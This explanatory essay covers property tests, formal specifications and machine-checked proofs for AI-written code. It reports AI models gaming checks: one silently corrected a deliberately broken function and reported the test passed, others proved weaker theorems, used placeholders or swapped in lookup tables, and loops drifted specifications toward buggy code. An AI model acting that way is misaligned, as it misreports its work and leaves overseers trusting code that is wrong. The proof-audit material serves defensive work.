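Properties are harder to write for a change to a large project than for a contest problem. In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write conditions on the inputs and outputs of the functions involved in each SWE-bench Verified issue. A set of conditions succeeded if it accepted the behaviour of the repaired project and rejected that of the faulty one. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, succeeded on 20.2% of the 500 tasks. Most errors came from mishandling the project's dependencies, so a newer agent that can run its conditions and correct them would probably do better.

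### What property tests cost

Writing a good property takes more thought than writing an example, because the tester has to find a statement that is always true and write a generator that produces only valid inputs. Models have become much better at this. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), the best model, GPT-4, captured at most 21% of the documented properties of 40 library functions. Naziri and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 cost about $2.20 per feature in model fees on the ten large programs. They also spent about 30 minutes, with a model's help, writing the code that starts and sends input to each kind of program that a test can't call directly.

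Some properties are hard to check even when the tester understands them well. The cronie manual explains which lines of a schedule are settings and which are jobs, but the program never shows how it has read a line. The agent got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, followed by the line it was testing. If cronie reported an error, it had read that line as another setting.

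False alarms make a loop reject correct solutions. Retrying doesn't help if a property is false for some valid inputs, because every correct program fails as soon as the generator draws one of them. A tester can reduce this risk before starting a loop by running each property on the visible tests' inputs and expected outputs, as He and colleagues' system does, and by reading the first few shrunk failures.

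Run time grows with the number of inputs. In the HumanEval experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, property tests took 2.5 seconds on average, while example tests took 1.0 seconds. The difference is larger for slow programs. If one run takes two seconds, testing each candidate takes over three minutes with 100 inputs and more than half an hour with 1,000. A loop can save most of that time by trying each candidate on about 20 inputs first, which should catch the most common faults. It then runs the full 1,000 only on a candidate it is about to accept.

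## What does a machine-checked proof rule out, and what does it cost?

Property-based tests only sample a program's inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. The proof shows that the program meets its formal specification, but not that the specification describes the intended behavior.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A formal specification usually consists of a *precondition*, which must be true before the program runs, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when it finishes. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list contains at least one number. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

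Logicians write {*P*} *C* {*Q*} for the claim that if *P* holds and the program *C* runs and finishes, then *Q* holds afterwards. For a function that turns an input *x* into an output *y*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write the claim as

for all *x* and *y*, if *P*(*x*) and *y* = *C*(*x*), then *Q*(*x*, *y*).

A program that never finishes satisfies this for any *Q*, so verification tools usually demand a separate proof that the program halts.

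A small example shows how a tool can establish such a claim without running anything. Two variables `a` and `b` start with the values *A* and *B*, and a program swaps them with the steps `t = a`, `a = b`, `b = t`. The postcondition is that `a` equals *B* and `b` equals *A*. The tool works backwards from it:

1. Before `b = t`, it must be true that `a` equals *B* and `t` equals *A*.
2. Before `a = b`, it must be true that `b` equals *B* and `t` equals *A*.
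3. Before `t = a`, it must be true that `b` equals *B* and `a` equals *A*.

That last condition describes the program's starting state, so the swap works for every pair of values. *CASP* (Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a C version, which also needs a precondition that both variables refer to memory the program may use.

Loops are harder because the number of passes can vary. Someone has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. For example, a program for the distinct-numbers task might sort the list, then read it from left to right and copy each number that differs from the last one copied. A suitable invariant is that the output so far is strictly ascending and contains exactly the values read so far. Once the program has read the whole list, the invariant is the same as the postcondition.

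### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a similar verifier for Rust, search for the proof automatically. They turn the program and its specification into logical formulas, much as in the swap example, and pass these to a solver. If the solver succeeds, nobody has to write out a proof. If it fails, the program may be wrong, but a correct program can also fail because an invariant is missing or the solver ran out of time. Hertzberg and colleagues used a similar tool for C and gave it at most 60 seconds per formula.

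In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, mostly using *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean turns the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every one. Because the kernel rejects any invalid step, a faulty tactic can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted.

The two approaches mix well. *WybeCoder* (2026) combines an automatic solver with written Lean proofs.

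### The distinct numbers, specified

The specification of the distinct-numbers function takes two lines of Lean:

```lean
def Spec (xs ys : List Int) : Prop :=
  List.Pairwise (· < ·) ys ∧ ∀ x, x ∈ ys ↔ x ∈ xs
```

Here `xs` is the input and `ys` the output. The part before the `∧` ("and") requires every number in the output to be smaller than all the numbers after it. The rest requires a value to be in the output exactly when it is in the input. There is no precondition, since the function should work on every list of whole numbers. To prove a program correct, the solver has to prove this theorem:

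```lean
theorem distinct_correct (xs : List Int) : Spec xs (distinct xs)
```

Like the property-based test with the same two conditions, the specification allows only one output for each input, because a set of numbers has only one ascending order.

So if a program returns anything else on even one list, the theorem is false and has no valid proof. A lookup table with the three test answers and a fixed guess for other inputs gets `[5, 4]` wrong, and adding a million more entries would still leave other lists wrong. A table that falls back on a correct program can pass, but then the whole program is correct.

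An attempt to prove `list(set(xs))` correct also fails, even if nobody has thought of the input `[1000, 1]`. A proof can use only what the definitions state. If the formal description of a set follows Python's documentation, which guarantees no order, the output can't be proved to be ascending.

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) makes this uniqueness a general rule. In this language, people write only specifications and a model writes the Dafny code. For each function, the model must prove that the code meets the specification, that every permitted input has a valid output, and that any two valid outputs for the same input are equal. The specification therefore determines the output, and the model chooses only how to compute it.

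When a loop must prove each solution before accepting it, *w* is zero in the formula *w* / (*r* + *w*), apart from faults in the checker or the specification. The loop needs more attempts on a hard task, but the solutions it accepts are no more likely to be wrong. The solver can also read every error message, because there are no hidden test inputs for it to learn.

### What the proof takes on trust

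The guarantee covers all inputs that satisfy the precondition, relative to the specification. It also depends on several things that the proof itself doesn't establish:

| Trusted part | What could go wrong | Usual precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The proof establishes the wrong property | People read it |
| Proof checker | A bug lets a false proof through | Run independent checkers |
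| Axioms and unproved assumptions | A false one can prove anything | List them |
| Compiler | The machine code differs from the proved program | Check the compiled code |
| Hardware and unverified code | The computer doesn't behave as the proof assumes | Review and test |

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually complete list for a real system. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware (it has nothing to do with Lean's kernel). Its proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that start the system. They also assume that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory, so drivers for devices that access memory directly need their own verification. On some processors an automatic tool compares the compiled code with the C code, which removes the compiler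 from the list. The seL4 project considers these assumptions much more likely to cause problems than the logic or the proof checker.

Extra axioms are dangerous because they can introduce a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a part at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. The security firm used both versions to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had no bug, but the proof also relied on the compiler being correct, as Lean's list of the proof's axioms shows.

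Kernels have had bugs too. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that developers found very few serious ones for many years, until a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent would exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a difficult proof, but Breitner has not seen one do so unprompted. The usual protection is to check a proof with several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

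A Dafny proof relies on more trusted software than a Lean proof. Henniger and colleagues list as trusted Dafny itself, the intermediate tool Boogie and the solver Z3, along with their own translator and the code that connects programs to the outside world.

### Auditing a submitted proof

A loop that accepts proofs from a model can automate most of the precautions:

- Search for placeholders. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and gives only a warning. Dafny has `assume` and a label that declares a statement an axiom. Djinnlang rejects any solution that contains these, or that imports outside code or changes the verification settings.
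- List the axioms. Lean's `#print axioms` command traces everything a theorem depends on, including a `sorry` in another file. Most ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms: statements that imply each other are equal, related items become equal when a proof groups them together, and a proof may pick an element from any non-empty collection.
- Compare the theorem with a protected copy. A model could otherwise prove an easier theorem under the same name.
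- Rebuild in a clean folder. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, copy only the parts that the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the project before grading.
- Confirm that the program that runs is the one in the proof. Lean's `implemented_by` label lets an author substitute different code at run time, so a model could prove a correct function and run a lookup table. Ye and colleagues use fixed rules and a model judge to look for such tricks.

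These audits do catch suspected cheating. In *Vero*, the grader rejected the attempted proofs as cheating for 14% of the specifications that the strongest agent left unfinished.

Lean source files can also run code while Lean compiles them, so a malicious file might interfere with the check. Exporting the finished proof as plain data and checking it elsewhere is safer.

### What proofs cost before AI

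The usual benchmark for hand-written proofs is seL4. Its developers proved that 7,500 lines of C code behave as a formal specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that did the work, design, documentation, coding and verification took about 25 person-years, and the proof runs to 200,000 lines. That comes to about 300 verified lines of code per person-year and 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

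Much of the effort went into tools that later projects could reuse. NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the group worked, attributed 10 of the 25 person-years to formal frameworks and 12 to verifying the kernel. It estimated that a second verification would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for building a similar kernel by traditional engineering. NICTA also put the cost of the verification at $6 million, and the cost of certifying the kernel under a demanding conventional security standard at $87 million. The $87 million figure looks like a rule of thumb, since it is exactly $10,000 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines.

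Testing and early use exposed 16 bugs in the C code. Verification exposed another 144, along with about 150 in the design and 150 in the specification.

Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. Adding one later feature to seL4 changed less than 5% of its code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. This matters for a model working on an existing project, where almost every task is a change to existing code.

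### What AI-written proofs cost now

Results from early 2026 on small programs were mixed. *WybeCoder* raised the solve rate on Verina, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks, from 15% to 55% at small budgets. This counts both proofs and disproofs, which show that a task's claim is false. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), six models with ten model calls each solved a combined 263 of 423 Lean tasks (62.2%), more than a single model would have solved.

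*Vero* tests agents on whole projects. Ye and colleagues turned 43 real software projects into Lean, 13 of them from verified code in Dafny, Verus or the proof assistant Coq, and the rest from Python. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove all the specifications. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fully solved 27 of the 43. It proved 87.3% of the specifications overall, but one unproved specification is enough to leave room for a bug. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 projects and was still writing proofs when time ran out.

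Agents spent most of their time on proofs. GPT-5.5 finished a median of 65 lines of code within half an hour, and ended with 1,077 lines of proof. That ratio of proof to code, about 17 to 1, isn't far below seL4's. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. This let them prove all 250 of the specifications involved, compared with 201 for the original algorithms, but the simpler programs were less efficient.

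Newer models have done better, though on fewer programs. Henniger and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra three specifications, for a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models proved everything on the first run, although each used the verifier's error messages along the way. The prices are estimates based on the list prices of the models:

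| Program | Lines of specification | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | $51, 1.8 hours | $4.31, 13 minutes |
| Data compressor | 81 | $236, 6.3 hours | $8.87, 23 minutes |
| Interpreter | 166 | $73, 1.3 hours | $3.02, 13 minutes |

The totals are $360 and about $16, but they aren't strictly comparable because the logs for GPT-6 Astra omit one type of charge that made up most of the other bill. Three programs are too few to give a success rate, and the researchers chose ones that were fairly easy to specify.

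The cheaper programs were much slower. After a round of optimisation, GPT-6 Astra's Sudoku solver took 47.8 seconds on a set of hard puzzles, and Claude's took 0.13 seconds. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor crashed on a 4-megabyte text because it ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to track function calls. The proof was still valid, because Dafny's logic doesn't limit the stack. Proofs of this kind cover what a program returns, so anyone who cares about its speed or memory use still has to measure those.

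The largest program in the study is Djinnlang's own translator. GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof for it over several days, for an estimated $1,950. At seL4's rate, that much code would have taken about 16 person-years. An operating-system kernel in C is much harder to verify than a translator in Dafny, so the comparison exaggerates the saving, but models have probably still made proofs far cheaper.

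When a model can't find a proof, the programmer learns little about why. Henniger and colleagues point out that the specification may be impossible to satisfy, the proof may be hard or the model may be too weak, and all three produce the same timeout.

### Why mathematics is the favourable case

Mathematics suits proof checking because the statement to be proved is usually short, and nobody has to run the result. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. In 2026 Claude wrote a full Lean proof of it, following the argument that Wiles and Taylor published in the 1990s. Anthropic (2026) reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, uses only the three standard axioms and passed two independent external checkers. A reader can therefore judge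 whether the theorem is true from the statement and the axiom list, without reading the proof.

Checkers can settle a new result just as well. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes, Alpöge had worked with Claude and published a four-page note and the Lean code, without an ordinary paper. The code has 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

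1. The formal statement is the right one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem in the code is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid, according to several independent checkers.

Only the statement needed human judgement, and it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. The two-line statement requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

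Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the independent checker nanoda went through the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in only 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Sutherland had compiled the proof with a version of Lean that still had the bug Trail of Bits found, but this didn't matter because the proof's list of axioms contained only the three standard ones, and exploiting the bug requires another.

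Even a two-line statement depends on many definitions. Sutherland's export of the proof's five main statements, without their proofs, contains 51,692 definitions and supporting facts. Mathematicians share these definitions and use them constantly, so someone is likely to notice a mistake in one.

Software rarely has this advantage. The specification for Djinnlang's translator is 4,088 lines long, nearly as long as the 4,715 lines of code it specifies. Part of that length comes from error messages and from repetition that the designers included so the verifier could catch contradictions. Still, someone has to read the whole specification, and no community of experts has examined it.

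### Should AI-written code come with a proof by default?

Dijkstra recommended proofs over tests in 1972, but proofs took too much work for ordinary software. Henniger and colleagues think models change this. They propose that people write only specifications and a model writes the code and proof, which nobody reads. The model could write new code from the same specification at any time. They think this would also protect against a model that tries to sabotage its task, because the model would have no freedom over the program's output.

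Ye and colleagues argue that tests and human reviewers catch the failures people anticipate, whereas a proof excludes every bug the specification covers. They consider proofs most valuable for communication protocols and infrastructure, where rare bugs and security holes do the most damage.

The main doubt about machine-checked proofs concerns the specification. Henniger and colleagues cite several sceptics, including Dodds, who argues that most systems have only partial formal specifications that contradict each other. Von Hippel, Dougherty and their co-authors hold that the hard part is getting people's intentions into a specification, and that stronger models will not solve this. Lahiri has developed tests of whether a specification captures what its user wanted.

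Henniger and colleagues reply that specifications are often shorter than code and that a contradiction in a specification stops the proof. The model's failure to prove some requirements exposed four mistakes in the draft specification of their translator. But a proof attempt can expose only mistakes that make the specification inconsistent or incomplete, so if the programmer consistently asks for the wrong thing, the proof still succeeds.

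Proofs also don't cover every program or every kind of flaw. Djinnlang can't express programs whose parts run at the same time and share data, and *Vero* leaves out most such programs. Djinnlang's proofs also don't rule out leaking a secret through the time a program takes to run. Henniger and colleagues recommend their approach mainly for software that people write once and rely on for a long time.

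Cost is a weaker objection to proofs than it was. A proof costs a few dollars to a few hundred dollars per program, which is affordable for a compressor or a parser that many people will use. Proofs are much harder to justify for an issue in a large existing project, where the code usually has no formal specification to extend. The best model in *CodeSpecBench* could write adequate conditions for only a fifth of the SWE-bench Verified issues, and that does not include proving them. Programmers can also choose to prove only part of a system. The seL4 team verified most of the kernel and relied on manual review for the start-up code.

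## How can a proved program still be wrong?

A proof checker only compares a program with its formal specification. If the specification asks for the wrong thing, a program that does the wrong thing passes. In the specification of the distinct-numbers function, changing one symbol is enough:

```lean
def WeakSpec (xs ys : List Int) : Prop :=
  List.Pairwise (· < ·) ys ∧ ∀ x, x ∈ ys → x ∈ xs
```

The original specification had a two-way arrow, so a value had to be in the output exactly when it was in the input. The one-way arrow only requires every output value to come from the input. A function that always returns the empty list now meets the specification, and the proof takes a line or two, because an empty list has no numbers out of order and no values from outside the input.

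The lookup table can pass too, if it returns the empty list for every input it has no answer for. It also passes the three visible tests, so a loop that required both the tests and a proof would still accept it.

### Three faulty specifications

`WeakSpec` is too weak: it allows outputs that nobody wants. Published specifications have this fault too. In CLEVER, a collection of 161 Lean tasks, one task asks for the area of a triangle from its base and height. Nair and colleagues point out that the reference specification puts the rule for ordinary triangles inside a clause that applies only when the base is zero. The specification therefore does not constrain the answer for any ordinary triangle, and it accepts 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

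A specification can also have a precondition that no input satisfies. Suppose someone adds to the distinct-numbers specification the assumptions that the input is strictly ascending and that it contains a repeated number. No list meets both, so the theorem covers no inputs and is true whatever the program does. Even a function that always returns `[42]` is provably correct. A precondition that is too narrow can also let a wrong program pass. If it requires the input to be in ascending order, a program that removes duplicates without sorting is provably correct but fails on `[3, 1, 2]`.

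Finally, a specification can state the wrong intention precisely. Someone might read "the distinct numbers of a list" as the numbers that occur only once, and write the second half as `∀ x, x ∈ ys ↔ xs.count x = 1`. For `[2, 2]`, only the empty list satisfies this, although the intended answer is `[2]`. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, from the newsletter Computer Things, gives a real example with leftpad, a function that adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given width. A formally verified Lean version adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter with several marks, because it counts each mark as a character, while a reader sees one letter.

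Djinnlang requires a specification to allow exactly one output for each permitted input. This rule would catch `WeakSpec`, which allows both `[]` and `[1]` for the input `[1]`. It wouldn't catch the impossible precondition, because that leaves no permitted inputs to check, or the once-only reading, because that allows exactly one output for each list.

### Scoring a specification

A specification is *sound* if every correct program satisfies it and *complete* if no wrong program does. Barr and colleagues swap the two terms for test oracles, and papers on specifications use both conventions. It is safer to ask how many right answers a specification accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects.

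Testers can estimate both numbers from examples. They put an input and its known right answer into the specification and check whether the resulting statement is true, then do the same with wrong answers, which they can collect by running mutants of a correct program. For the distinct-numbers task, the right answers come from the three visible tests and the wrong ones from the three mutants used earlier: `[2, 2]` for the input `[2, 2]`, `[3, 2, 1]` for `[3, 1, 2]`, and `[1000, 1]` for `[1000, 1]`.

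| Specification | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Test inputs that the precondition allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| `WeakSpec` | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Original with `≤` instead of `<` | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Numbers that occur only once | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Original with the impossible precondition | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

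`WeakSpec` gets a perfect score because none of the three mutants drops a number. A mutant that drops the smallest number, returning `[2, 3]` for `[3, 1, 2]`, would show that the specification is too weak. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the wrong answers are varied enough.

The last row of the table matches a control experiment by Nair and colleagues, who tested a specification for returning any integer larger than the input, using the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Its precondition was always false, so it allowed none of the three inputs. Its postcondition still accepted all the valid outputs and rejected all the invalid ones, so a tester who scored only the postcondition would call the specification perfect.

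Scoring can also mark a correct specification as a failure. The study includes the distinct-numbers task, for which GPT-5.6 Sol correctly specified no repeats, strictly ascending order and the same values as the input. The evaluation software recorded that this specification accepted 0 of 5 right answers and rejected 0 of 15 wrong ones, because Lean had no automatic way to compute whether the statement was true. Across the four model setups, 469 specifications failed this kind of test, and 357 of those failures (76%) were errors in the evaluation software. The study therefore shows how such measurements go wrong, but it is a poor measure of how well GPT-5.6 Sol writes specifications.

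### How good are the specifications that models write?

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Each model saw the problem description and a correct program. The researchers then tested each specification on an average of 756 right answers per problem and on 10 wrong ones, which came from mutants. They counted a specification as accepting an answer only if a model could prove in Rocq that the answer met the specification.

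By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote adequate specifications for 46 of the 164 problems (28%), GPT-5 for 25, Claude Opus 4.5 for 24 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 2. Experts had also written a specification for every problem, over several person-weeks, but only 50 of those (30%) passed the right-answer stage. The same Gemini model attempted the proofs in both cases and often failed. A successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one may be due to a fault in either the specification or the prover. Yang and colleagues call this the "evaluation duality". The best model therefore came close to the experts, but we can't tell from this test how good either of them was.

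Many specifications failed earlier because Rocq couldn't read them. Of those that accepted every right answer, none was found to accept a wrong one. This is only mild evidence that weak specifications are rare on short, simple problems, because each problem had just ten mutants and a proof was attempted only when a model first judged that the specification accepted the wrong answer.

The risk is greater in a retry loop, where the program may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 500 correct and 903 wrong C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models each wrote a formal specification for every program from its code and the problem description, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met its specification.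 If the specification is faithful, a wrong program should fail.

| Model | Correct programs that passed, of 500 | Wrong programs that passed, of 903 | Specification copied the code | Specification too weak | Wrong share if half the programs are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 36 | 33 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 | 35 | 39% |

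The last column is calculated from the two pass rates. When the models could see the program while writing the specifications, the wrong share was between 13% and 39%, about the same as with weak tests. Proofs against the right specification would bring it close to zero.

For all three models, the specification copied the code's wrong behaviour more often than it was simply too weak. One of the correct programs shows how copying can make a proof easier. The problem builds a diamond-shaped figure step by step, each time adding all the cells that touch the sides of the previous figure, and asks for the number of cells in the *n*th figure. The program returned 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote that the result must equal 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, and the proof succeeded at once. When it also saw the description, it wrote a step-by-step definition, and the verifier couldn't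 prove that the program's formula matched it. The first proof would have succeeded even if the formula had been wrong, because it only compared the formula with itself.

Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that was both valid and faithful. The true figure may be higher for GPT-5.5, because the automatic labelling couldn't classify 303 of its 727 valid specifications, many of them complicated. The models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the results probably understate what they can do.

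In one experiment, each model worked out the conditions from the description alone before it saw the code. This raised the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs only from 676 to 680 across all three models. Adding rounds of repair, with the verifier's messages as feedback, raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251. When a program is wrong, the verifier's error message may be correct, and a model that edits the specification until the error disappears moves the specification closer to the buggy behavior.

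Reasoning in ordinary language did better on this benchmark. With a method called HoarePrompt, a model describes the program's state after each step in words and then gives a verdict. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones this way, for a wrong share of 7% if half the programs are correct. The verifier accepted 25% and 4%. (The paper gives a much worse error rate for the formal method, 74%, because it counts every wrong program without a faithful specification as an error, even if the verifier rejected it.)

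Specifications can also describe the middle of a program. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, had models insert assertions between the steps of a correct program, such as "the intervals are in order of their starting points" before a step that merges them. They ran the assertions instead of proving them, and scored them much like the specifications above:

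- An assertion is *valid* if it runs without an error.
- Its *correctness* is the share of tests reaching it on which it always holds in the correct program.
- Its *completeness* is the share of mutants on which it fails, counting only mutants whose fault comes before the assertion and could affect it.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.89 for validity, 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. Most of its assertions ran, but they missed about three-quarters of the relevant faults. A typical useless assertion is that a list has at least zero elements, which is true whether or not the program is correct.

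The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples that held on every test and failed on at least 90% of the relevant mutants. On 150 new contest problems, correctness rose to 0.81 and completeness to 0.68. So models can learn to write stronger assertions from training examples filtered by execution. The models improved less at judging whether a whole program is right. For the smallest model, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.31.

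### Bugs in software that people had proved

Csmith tests compilers by generating random C programs. In 2011 its developers reported on CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. According to the April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Csmith's developers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes.

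Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers. They report, in a passage quoted by Faria (2017), that the bugs were in the specification, the verification tools and the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols themselves and found none.

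*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. For example, if it doesn't guarantee that a server runs each request at most once, a customer whose computer resends a payment could pay twice without the server violating the specification.

The program tested in the blog post was lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. Lean (2026) presents the work with the theorem that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. This theorem alone is a weak specification, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip also has proofs about the compressed format, and it passed zlib's test suite, which a program that returned its input unchanged would fail.

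For the test, a Claude agent received the code without its theorems, so that it wouldn't know the code was verified. It ran the program more than 105 million times on randomly altered files, a method called fuzzing. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The agent also found a memory bug in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct. Regehr (2026), who helped to write Csmith, compared the result with fuzzing CompCert about 15 years earlier. However, this kind of fuzzing looks for crashes and memory errors, so it wouldn't show that a specification requires the wrong output.

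Specifications written by experts do contain such mistakes. A developer of the cryptographic library HACL\* recalls in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that in nine years of use, the team twice found bugs in the high-level specifications and had to change the code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C stubs, although there are only 1,800 lines of these, compared with about 135,000 lines of generated code.

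Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported three the same day, two of them in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The decompression function there multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, it has to add half the divisor before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and is the right amount for the neighbouring function, which divides by 3,329. As a result, decompressing zero could give 832 instead of 0.

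The program used the right constant, so it could not be proved to meet this specification, and a serious attempt would have exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them, and the error stayed in the file for about 18 months. The third bug was a false lemma stating that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit. The default settings skipped that proof too, while the documentation listed the module as verified.

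Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developer, but the faulty formulas are easy to check by hand. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), by a Symbolic Software researcher, later raised the count to thirteen vulnerabilities in the developer's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs.

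In all these cases, I would expect a loop to inherit the problem with unverified code, and to do worse on specifications.

Experts wrote most of the specifications above, and the code came from published standards, so a mistake in either usually made the two disagree. If a model writes the specification by reading its own code, the two agree even where both are wrong.

### Who should write the specification?

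When one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, the easiest way to finish is to weaken the specification. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to cheat. A specification that mirrors the code is often the easiest to prove, as the diamond formula was, so a model that can't find a proof may move towards that kind of specification.

The essay *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* (von Hippel et al., 2026) warns that a formal proof may not prove what its reader thinks. A definition can accidentally make a theorem trivial, for example by assuming that the program always finishes. A model can also verify a different program from the one it was given. Von Hippel and co-authors once asked an early version of Gemini to write a property-based test for a sorting function they had deliberately broken. Gemini corrected the function while copying it, ran the test on the corrected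 copy and reported that the test passed.

One reader replied that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort, and that its developers could make it robust against a dishonest model. The reader writes the top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are random and not the result of manipulation. This is a sensible precaution, but it only stops a model from weakening the statement on purpose. A model can still read the statement and exploit a gap that a person left by accident.

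Another reader suggested writing the software in Lean from the start, which removes the risk that a translation differs from the original. One of the essay's authors replied that most people will keep using Python and TypeScript, so somebody has to connect existing code to the proof assistant.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, divides the work in a similar way: the verifier checks the answer, and the human checks the question, which is the specification. But a specification can run to thousands of lines, as it did for Djinnlang's translator, and few people will read that much logic carefully. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had already listed the complexity of specifications among the reasons why program verification would be hard to justify.

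A model can reasonably draft a long specification if a person approves it before the loop starts and the solver can't change it afterwards. The person can test the draft as well as read it, for example by asking a second model for a plainly wrong program and a proof that the program meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is certainly too weak or its precondition excludes too much, but a failed proof shows little, for the reason Yang and colleagues give. Trying this with the empty-list function would have exposed `WeakSpec` immediately.

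This test can't detect a misunderstanding of what the program should do, because the attacker would rely on the same misunderstanding to decide which programs are wrong. Worked examples can detect it. For instance, the visible test on `[2, 2]` fails under the once-only reading, because the programmer who wrote its expected answer wanted `[2]`.

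## Do stronger checks hold when models are trained against them?

The checks described so far filter the output of a finished model, but developers also use checks to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and the training procedure rewards attempts that pass a check by making similar attempts more likely. A false accept during training therefore does more damage than letting one wrong program through, because it can teach the model to write that program again.

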